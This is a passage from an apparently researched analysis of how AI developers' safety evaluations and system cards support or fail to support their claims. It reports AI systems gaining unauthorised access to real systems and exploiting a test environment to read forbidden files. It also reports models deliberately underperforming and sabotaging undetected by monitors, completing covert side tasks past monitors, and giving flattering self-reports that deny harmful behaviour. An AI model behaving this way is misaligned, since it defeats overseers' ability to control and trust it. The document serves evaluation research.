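A second case concerns RE-Bench, seven research engineering tasks that METR designed to measure how well models can do AI research. A score of 0 matches the model's starting solution, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Anthropic reported an average of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified version of four of the tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's score for the previous model, often called Sonnet 3.6, was 0.21, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on these tasks. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was thus ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

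Anthropic warned that differences in its infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation was the real reason for the gap, but this can't be confirmed or ruled out from the published figures. A score of 0.51 would not have shown that the model could replace an expert, either. Given the gap, a reader should put a wider margin of error around such a score than the differences between a single tester's attempts would suggest.

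Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench, counting one attempt per task, and later recalculated the same model's score to allow for several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and concludes that the model had still not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Both ways of counting are legitimate. A single attempt shows what a user can expect from one run, while several attempts show what a patient user can get by keeping the best result. The second is usually more relevant to a claim that a model lacks a capability, because a model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 65 percent of the time.

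In 2026 RE-Bench had a different problem, as it had become too easy for at least one model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page of results taken from METR's published logs, lists success rates of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures count each attempt as a success or a failure, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.24 or 0.51. But a success rate close to 1 means developers can hardly use this test any longer to argue that their best models lack the ability. A test can stop supporting rule-out claims within about a year, and the developer then needs a harder one to make the same claim about its next model.

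Testers can also overstate what a model can do. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a better method of detecting cheating had found nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. This correction is much smaller than the gaps in the earlier cases, and it is little evidence that elicitation no longer matters, because Anthropic only changed how it marked the answers and didn't run the test again.

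### Ruling out the alternatives

A developer can make a clean result more informative by gathering evidence against the other explanations for it. The most direct way is to run a positive control, which checks that the test detects the property in a case known to have it. Medical laboratories routinely do this with samples known to be infected. For deception, the developer could train some copies of Heron to deceive users, then give testers a mix of these and ordinary copies without telling them which are which.

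The rule of three also applies to the controls. If the test catches all of 20 independently made deceptive copies, its miss rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. If the prior probability that Heron is deceptive is 10 percent, a clean result would then leave up to a 1.6 percent chance that it is. To show with 95 percent confidence that the sensitivity is at least 95 percent, the developer would need about 60 controls and no misses. Making that many is a lot of work, but publishing even the result for 20 would give readers a measured range for the sensitivity instead of a guess.

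That range is reliable only to the extent that the controls resemble the dangerous behavior being tested for. A copy trained to deceive may do so crudely and often, while deception that arose by accident in ordinary training could be rarer and harder to detect. Positive controls also provide little evidence about whether Heron behaves differently in tests, unless some of the controls also behave differently in tests.

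Some published tests include a weaker kind of control. Anthropic had expert solutions for its tests of autonomous work, which showed that the tasks were solvable. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed one, readers could rule out a broken task but not poor elicitation. Anthropic also noted that in simulated attacks on computer networks, the model tended to stop after extracting only part of the data. A user might get past this by telling it to continue, so this kind of failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

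Human baselines help show whether a test is too hard. If people who certainly have a dangerous skill fail the test, a model's failure can't show that it lacks the skill. In Anthropic's test of virology knowledge, the human experts did well only in their own subfields, but the company's threshold required expert-level answers across all of them. A model could therefore stay below the threshold while knowing as much as a specialist in the one subfield that an attacker needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the human baseline on this test, and Anthropic's claim to have ruled out dangerous capabilities relied on other evidence, including experts' probing of the model and trials with human participants.

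Testers can address weak elicitation by using several methods that don't share the same flaw. Suppose a reader thinks a test is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 95 percent or 10 percent, depending on whether the prompts are good. One clean result lowers the reader's probability of danger from 10 percent to 5.0 percent. A second clean run with the same prompts lowers it only to 4.3 percent, because bad prompts would probably miss the danger both times. If the second clean result instead comes from a test with independently designed prompts, and the reader is equally unsure about those, the probability falls to 2.4 percent.

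It also helps to know whether the score is still rising as testers put in more effort. On the memory-error tests, while the shortcut was still available, Glazunov and Brand raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.53 to 0.67 by doubling the number of attempts from 20 to 40. Testers who stopped at 20 would have underestimated the model. If the score levels off under several different methods, the limit is more likely to lie in the model than in the testing. Readers can rarely check this, since Reed and colleagues found that all three reports they compared lacked detailed lists of elicitation conditions.

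Outside testers can find mistakes that a developer has missed or has little incentive to look for, but they must be free to change the method. The Project Zero researchers first repeated Meta's test exactly, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02, lower than Meta's 0.05. If they had stopped there, they would have confirmed a result that was reproducible but badly misleading. They found the missing 95 percent only because they could give the model different tools and run the test again.

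## How specific are the safety claims in published evaluation reports?

Leading AI developers publish many exact test scores in their evaluation reports, but they rarely state which scores would have changed their conclusions. Three researchers found this gap in reports from spring 2025. It remained in 2026, although some of the newer claims are specific enough that evidence could disprove them.

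### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues assessed OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM checklist. They assessed only the chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 can apply at once because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic ones.

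Two analysts independently marked most of the evaluations and wrote down their reasons, but only one did the first round for the Gemini report because time was short. All three researchers then reviewed the marks together and settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for objections before finalizing the marks.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one evaluation in the reports earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. These totals take the best result on each criterion across all the companies' reports, and individual evaluations did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 for any evaluation, and Google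 at most 5 of 19.

No company met the other seven criteria. None printed an example question, described its elicitation in full or named concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic came closest on the last point because it published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but readers couldn't tell how the results combined, for example whether crossing four thresholds out of ten would have changed the verdict. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but did not publish them in the report.

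Reed and colleagues' best example of a missing detail concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. So o3 had improved, but OpenAI's format was probably too easy to show the difference. OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but readers had no warning that the format could hide progress.

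A missing comparison can mislead in the same way. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (In the virology test the experts had taken the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

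The audit covers only three reports from a few months of 2025 and one kind of risk. It leaves out trials with human participants and experts' attempts to draw dangerous help from a model, although companies base their conclusions partly on these. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably have given different marks. They also chose companies that disclosed a lot, and others disclosed less. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned tests of automated cyberattacks but gave no quantitative results. However, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

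### Conclusions without a stated test

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman had already criticised companies for not saying what would change their minds.

One of his examples is Google's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities because it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". A model that got people through nine stages out of ten, or through all of them on most attempts, would fit this description. Google supported the claim with scores on six multiple-choice tests and a mention of open-ended probing by experts. Google did not say whether it thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or whether it thought the model would be safe even if it were stronger.

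Another example is OpenAI's claim that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden string of text. OpenAI's Deep Research had solved 70 percent of them. OpenAI didn't say what "sufficiently" meant, so its claim would have been equally compatible with a score of 7 percent.

Reed and colleagues, who put their findings to the companies, describe the best defence of this practice. Nobody yet knows how much weight each kind of evidence deserves, so developers may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole rather than bind themselves to fixed thresholds. This is a fair reason not to let a single benchmark decide, especially since a model can answer questions better than experts and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. But a developer can keep its discretion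 and still publish which results would normally worry it, as Reed and colleagues recommend. If it then departed from this guide, it could explain why, and readers would at least know that it had.

### Eleven claims from 2026

By 2026 the reports were longer and the models much stronger. On 1 September, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos 5.1. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, and the card's main claims also appear in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Google measures its models against Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that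 Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached a lower "alert threshold" for cyber capabilities but not the critical level.

The table lists eleven headline claims from these documents, each with an observation that would contradict it. The classification is the author's, not the companies'.

| Claim | What would contradict it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1: the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Nothing definite, since even a catastrophe is compatible with a low risk | Nobody |
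| Mythos 5.1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Nothing definite without a figure for "strong" | Nobody |
| Mythos 5.1: it cannot stand in for a world-leading specialist in developing new biological or chemical weapons | A team without such a specialist completing the work with the model's help | Experts with special access, using safe substitutes for the real task |
| Mythos 5.1: it is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers | The model doing the jobs of senior researchers at a competitive cost | Anthropic |
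| Mythos 5.1: there is no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress attributable to AI | Progress at twice the earlier pace for a long period, mainly because of AI | Anthropic, and perhaps an auditor |
| Mythos 5.1: certain workarounds of safeguards occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | A recount of the logs that finds more than 1 in 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Astra: it meets the Critical cyber threshold | Evidence that its new attacks needed human guidance, or used known flaws | Software maintainers and testers with full access |
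| Astra: it drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in 54,000 simulated tasks | A rerun in which both draw similar numbers | OpenAI |
| Astra: it withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in a test | A rerun with a clearly lower rate | OpenAI |
| Astra: it is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitors catching both equally often | OpenAI and testers who can read the model's reasoning |
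| Gemini 3.1 Pro: it is below Google's critical cyber level | A demonstration of the capability that defines the level | Skilled testers with access to the model |

Nine of the eleven claims are specific enough that they could turn out to be false, which is better than the complaints of 2025 might suggest. But outsiders could contradict only about four of them without a developer's private records, and some of those four would still require unusual access. Google's claim is more informative because it places the model between two levels, whereas "below the critical level" alone would fit a model with no cyber skills at all.

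Most of the claims with exact numbers describe one set of test runs. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read. OpenAI reports that the share of these attacks its models withstood rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so the attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. The 99.79 percent covers only the attacks tested, and would still be true if someone invented an attack that always worked. On 9 September, six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added a similar warning to it, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

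Readers also need the counts behind a ratio to judge how strong the evidence is. "Half as many flags" would be strong evidence if GPT-5.6 Sol had drawn 2,000 flags and Astra 1,000. If the counts had been 12 and 6, and the two models behaved equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large in Astra's favour about 12 percent of the time. Whatever the counts, the result depends on what the monitoring system flags, and OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning.

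That last finding is one of the more informative claims in the table, partly because few readers would suspect a developer of inventing an unwelcome result. OpenAI found that under adversarial conditions Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being noticed, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that its monitors missed.

### Thresholds that a model can cross without consequence

Anthropic kept its claim that its models lack "strong" covert capabilities despite more concerning results on one test. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well on it as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in up to 22 percent of attempts, while Mythos Preview had reached 15 percent against the weaker monitor Anthropic used when it released that model. Anthropic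 concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker than before. The stronger monitor is a reasonable argument for that, and another test, SHADE-Arena, showed no increase over Mythos Preview. But readers can't tell what success rate would count as "strong" if 22 percent does not.

The claim about new biological and chemical weapons has more evidence, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic asked teams of biologists, some generalists and some specialists, to develop a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. The graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' work from the specialists', and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise in this scenario. Mythos 5.1 also exceeded Anthropic's threshold on a test of predicting how viral shells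 behave. Anthropic had described success on that test as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous capability.

Against this, Anthropic cites the experts who tried to design weapons with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas and tended to reassure users about obstacles until challenged. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, and no expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The conclusion may well be right, but it would be easier to hold Anthropic to it if the company committed to reversing it once, say, two independent experts gave a model a 4.

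For influence campaigns, Anthropic did have a range of scores that it associated with its higher risk tier. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within that range. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured the effect on simulated people rather than real people. Both objections are sound, but they were equally true before the test. If a low score would have counted as reassurance, the only conclusion the test could have supported was that the risk was low.

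Developers also sometimes change a report's wording after publishing it. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, on 7 April and revised it three days later to clarify that some passages covered only risks from failures like those already found in that model, not all future alignment risks. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates in September, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a 13 October update to the card for Gemini 4 Argon. Such revisions can make a report more accurate, but someone checking a prediction needs to know which version contained it.

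### "Low risk" and "no twofold acceleration"

Anthropic's claims about misalignment and the speed of research appear in the same system card but use very different standards. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. It defines the threat fairly carefully, as a model that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide what it does. But it doesn't attach a probability or time period to "low".

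The label has also been unstable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in its summary that alignment risk "remains" low. A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, it wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely in June to include "very low", but if a developer can describe one assessment with either term, outsiders can't learn much from a move between them. Comparisons are more informative. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic called the risk very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", which at least ranks the models.

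The second claim is about AI doing AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic says its threshold is met if models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To judge whether progress has accelerated that much, it looks for a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. This is specific enough that Anthropic's own staff could discover if the claim was false.

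The qualifications still leave room for argument. Anthropic could explain a fast quarter as luck because it wasn't "sustained", or a fast year as the result of better hardware because it wasn't "attributable" to AI. The baseline can also change. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic now interprets that jump as a one-time upward shift in the trend, not a lasting increase in the rate of progress, because later models have stayed about as far above the old trend. This could easily be correct, but the index rises too slowly to confirm it soon. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95 percent interval of 158.2 to 169.0 for Mythos 5.1.

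Faster employees don't necessarily produce proportionately faster progress. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff said on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as having no AI help, yet Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. Both can be true if AI speeds up only some of the work. If AI makes half the work four times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, overall progress is 1.6 times as fast. If it speeds up two thirds of the work by that much, progress is exactly twice as fast. In this example, whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold of doubled progress would depend on whether the share was above or below two thirds, which outsiders can't measure.

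Outsiders can check parts of the claim about researchers. Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and the model has to diagnose problems that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent, and it published that threshold in August, before Mythos 5.1's result. The threshold is close to a falsification condition, but it works in only one direction, because a score of 90 percent wouldn't prove that the model could do the job. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test, because it consists of Anthropic's private records.

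METR received a private supplement for its review of Anthropic's February risk report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The supplement included an internal review and some results of monitoring for signs of faster research. The exchange affected the published argument. METR (2026) released both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

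METR's check of Mythos 5.1 was narrower. Anthropic gave it ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and METR ran three tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This agrees with Anthropic's view, but METR said it was not verifying compliance with any specific threshold. It also did not assess how Anthropic calculates the acceleration, though it suspected that the staff had overestimated their productivity. The most direct evidence, Anthropic's internal indicators of research speed, is largely redacted from the public risk report. Anthropic adds that these indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

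An outside check of this kind also needs the developer's agreement. METR lists fifteen reports on the autonomous capabilities of models from March 2023 to September 2026, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5. It produced twelve in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free access. It also proposes methods for measuring how much automation speeds up research inside a company, which could make a claim like Anthropic's much easier to audit.

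### Did the incidents of 2026 contradict anything?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one of several. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were being tested without cyber safeguards, and that a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK's AISI reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

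Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low six days before it first disclosed the break-ins. These incidents didn't contradict the rating, because it concerns actions that substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, and nobody has suggested that the break-ins did that. The models also attacked outside systems during tests, whereas Anthropic's rating is about a model misusing access and trust that people have given it.

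The incidents did weaken the case for the rating. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presents as a response to the cybersecurity incidents. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. So a series of unauthorised break-ins moved the rating by one step on a scale without numbers. It is hard to say what non-catastrophic event would have contradicted such a rating.

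The evidence also had gaps. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident when it published its new rating. In August Anthropic also found a fourth case of its own, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access in January. No one had noticed this by February, when Anthropic argued that the overall risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The January case does not make that statement false either, but Anthropic was missing a relevant fact when it made it.

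More definite statements about the same events were easier to correct. Anthropic had found the first three cases by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later explained that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which it discovered while gathering material for METR. Anyone who had taken three as the complete count could then see that it was wrong. Network logs could similarly refute a developer's claim that a model had no internet access during a test, such as Anthropic's claim about the test with viral shells.

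A human failure in the same period came closer to contradicting an earlier claim. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 remained low "given our current mitigations". That conclusion depends on whether the safeguards are actually running. The August report disclosed that some contractors' conversations had gone for eleven months without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the result as a retroactive downgrade of the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The gap affected contractors and not ordinary customers, so the May sentence may be literally true. But a more specific claim, that every conversation passes through the classifiers, would have been false, and someone could have found that out by checking the traffic.

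Some incidents appear in the same document as the reassuring claim. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it in the card that assesses overall risk as low. That is much better than hiding it, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose. Readers can use the incident to form their own view of the model, but not to test the overall risk rating, because Anthropic hasn't said how many such incidents, or how serious an incident, it would take to change that rating.

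### A failed test

The test results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra are a clearer example of findings that went against a developer. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it had permission to do. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within such limits.

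The failure makes such a claim more informative. Readers now know that one model did not pass and that OpenAI gave up a planned release as a result, which is a considerable sacrifice. This gives them some reason to think that GPT-6 Astra's better result isn't only due to a test that no model could fail.

How much this case shows depends on details missing from the news report, especially how often GPT-6.1 Astra went outside its scope and how often OpenAI would have tolerated that. If the company had set a limit in advance, the case would show that its test can stop a release. If it looked at the results and only then decided they were too bad, in the weeks after its agents' break-in had made headlines, the same results might have passed at a time with less press coverage. Publishing the limit and both models' scores would let readers tell these explanations apart.

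## Do AI systems' statements about themselves describe the system that makes them?

Outsiders can seldom rerun a developer's tests, but anyone with access to a model can ask it how it would behave. Suppose Heron answers, "I sometimes give in when a user insists, especially on subjects I know less well." This answer is specific enough to check and may well be true. But if it is also true of every other AI assistant, a reader who already knew how assistants behave has learned nothing about Heron from it.

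### Personal or generic?

In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a description of their character. On average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Forer had given everyone the same text, taken largely from an astrology book. This tendency to accept a generic description as a personal one is now known as the Forer effect. The students judged how well the description fitted them without checking whether it fitted other people just as well.

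Readers of AI self-reports can make the same mistake. Suppose that when users push back, a typical assistant abandons 10 percent of its correct answers in mathematics and 40 percent in law. If Heron does the same and predicts both figures, its prediction is perfect. But someone who had never used Heron could have made the same prediction from the figures for a typical assistant.

So a self-report is informative about a particular model only if it predicts that model's behaviour better than a description of AI assistants in general would. The information it adds is I(R; B | G), the mutual information between the report R and the behaviour B given the generic description G. This is zero in the example. It would be above zero if Heron were unusual in giving in more often in mathematics than in law, and its answers reflected that.

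### Twelve models predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar published the results of such a test in September 2026, covering nine evaluations and 12 model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning mode. The evaluations covered knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to pushback, choosing a wrong answer because it earned more points, lying under pressure, misusing tools, two measures of an airline customer service agent's behavior, and harmful actions such as blackmail.

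In the pushback evaluation, a model answered 20 questions in each of 57 academic subjects, and a simulated user then insisted on a different answer. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Separately, they asked the model to predict this rate for each subject, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates. A model that answers "never" for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't distinguish between subjects.

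The table gives the average correlation with a model's measured behaviour, using situations that the researchers had held back for a final test.

| Information available | Subject of the question | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model itself | +0.19 |
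| The same record, read by another model | The model with that record | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | +0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw the exact items, but the correlation was still +0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves. The average behaviour of the other models was by far the best predictor, and using it didn't require asking the models any questions.

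The +0.35 for other models' answers somewhat exaggerates their advantage, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. It is fairer to test each model's answers separately. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so almost none of their accuracy was specific to the model answering.

Measurement noise can't explain these results. If a model's true rate of giving in is 20 percent, a measurement based on 20 questions will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, so even perfect predictions of the true rates wouldn't correlate perfectly with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could achieve (the noise ceiling) and left out cases where it was below about 0.71. In the median case, models that saw the exact items reached 27 percent of the ceiling, while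 direct self-reports reached none of it.

A model can also fail this test because it behaves like other models, which leaves nothing specific to it to know. On the knowledge questions, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, since they mostly did badly on the same subjects. The figure was about 97 percent on the airline evaluation that counted forbidden actions, such as changing a booking against company policy. There the question about the model itself gave a correlation of +0.11, compared with −0.09 for the generic question. On the other airline measure, how often the agent passed a customer to a human, the correlations were +0.22 and +0.02. But each of these correlations rests on only seven situations per model, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well, at +0.24 and +0.21.

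Models may still know something about themselves. After the researchers statistically removed what the average behaviour of other models could predict, self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with behaviour. Some of this correlation could come from skill at reading the items that the average doesn't capture. For direct self-reports, the correlation was +0.04, and the uncertainty range included zero.

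The largest models were no better at direct self-report than the small ones, though the range, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar recorded 13 predictions before scoring the final test. Nine were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong. In their earlier data, models had seemed to describe their own behaviour unusually well on two of the evaluations, but this advantage disappeared in the final test. Researchers running a smaller study could easily have stopped at the earlier result and reported that the models had self-knowledge.

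All nine evaluations are public, and models may have behaved differently because they recognised them. Some of the best-behaved models never misbehaved on certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict. On the long agent tasks, models saw only the opening situation, not how it would develop. Most importantly, these correlations compare situations within one model, so a model could fail to predict where it behaves worse and still correctly predict that it behaves worse than other models overall.

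### A flattering "never"

Models answered differently about themselves than about AI agents in general, mostly in their own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, direct self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than answers to the same question about AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test items. On knowledge, where a high rate is good, the models rated themselves higher than AI agents in general.

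Part of the reason may be that a model asked whether it "would" do something harmful tends to state a policy ("I would not"), while a model asked about a typical assistant estimates a frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of the answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when the researchers changed only the subject of the question. When the researchers explained more clearly what they were measuring, the denials sometimes became firmer. One small Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring answer 75 percent of the time, but predicted zero after the researchers described this as picking the wrong answer for points.

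A more flattering answer is sometimes more accurate. On the same evaluation, direct self-reports were on average only 2 points too low, while the generic estimates were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar also compared the two questions only after seeing the final results, so this comparison is less secure than the correlations. But the generic answers were closer to the measured rates on most of the harmful behaviours, so a reader has little reason to be reassured about a model that says "I would never do that".

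### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Earlier experiments had suggested that models can accurately report some facts about themselves. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second word. The models predicted these properties better than other models could. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions or write insecure code. Those models could then describe their new behavior, although the training had included no descriptions of it.

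Betley and colleagues also discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it harmful in unrelated areas. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves reflect this change. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the misalignment.

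At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, taking the worst of ten responses to each. They also asked the models to assess themselves in four ways. One was disguised: the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait such as "harmless" or "harmful". The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
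|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and rated themselves almost perfectly aligned. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79, much stronger than anything in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can get informative signals about a model's safety by asking it.

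The self-ratings were least accurate after corrective training, when a developer would most want to rely on them. After the corrective trivia training, the models still scored 0.43 for harmfulness, about six times their original level, but rated themselves at only 0.14. The smallest model trained on code became slightly more harmful after its corrective training, rising from 0.21 to 0.23. A developer who used self-ratings to check whether the corrective training had worked would have been too optimistic, particularly about the smaller models.

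The trivia result also has a simpler possible explanation. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself dishonest or harmful because that is the wrong answer. This explanation doesn't apply to the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings rose less, though those models were also less harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining anything internal. The experiment also didn't ask the models about AI assistants in general, so their answers may reflect a changed view of all assistants and not specifically of themselves.

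### When self-report and behaviour come apart

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), a later study that Anietta Weckauff also worked on, found the connection much less reliable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad example. They then showed each version descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked 150 times which it resembled more.

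| Training data | Prompts with a harmful response in ten tries | Answer about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | Misaligned in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned in every trial |
| Legal advice | 92% | Aligned in every trial |
| Security advice | 97% | Aligned in every trial |

The model trained on security advice gave a harmful response to the largest share of prompts, yet it always identified with the aligned system. In another test, the financial model was shown one of its own harmful responses next to an alternative, and it correctly picked its own as the more likely one 99 percent of the time. The insecure code model did so 14 percent of the time, although it recognised its own harmless responses 97 percent of the time.

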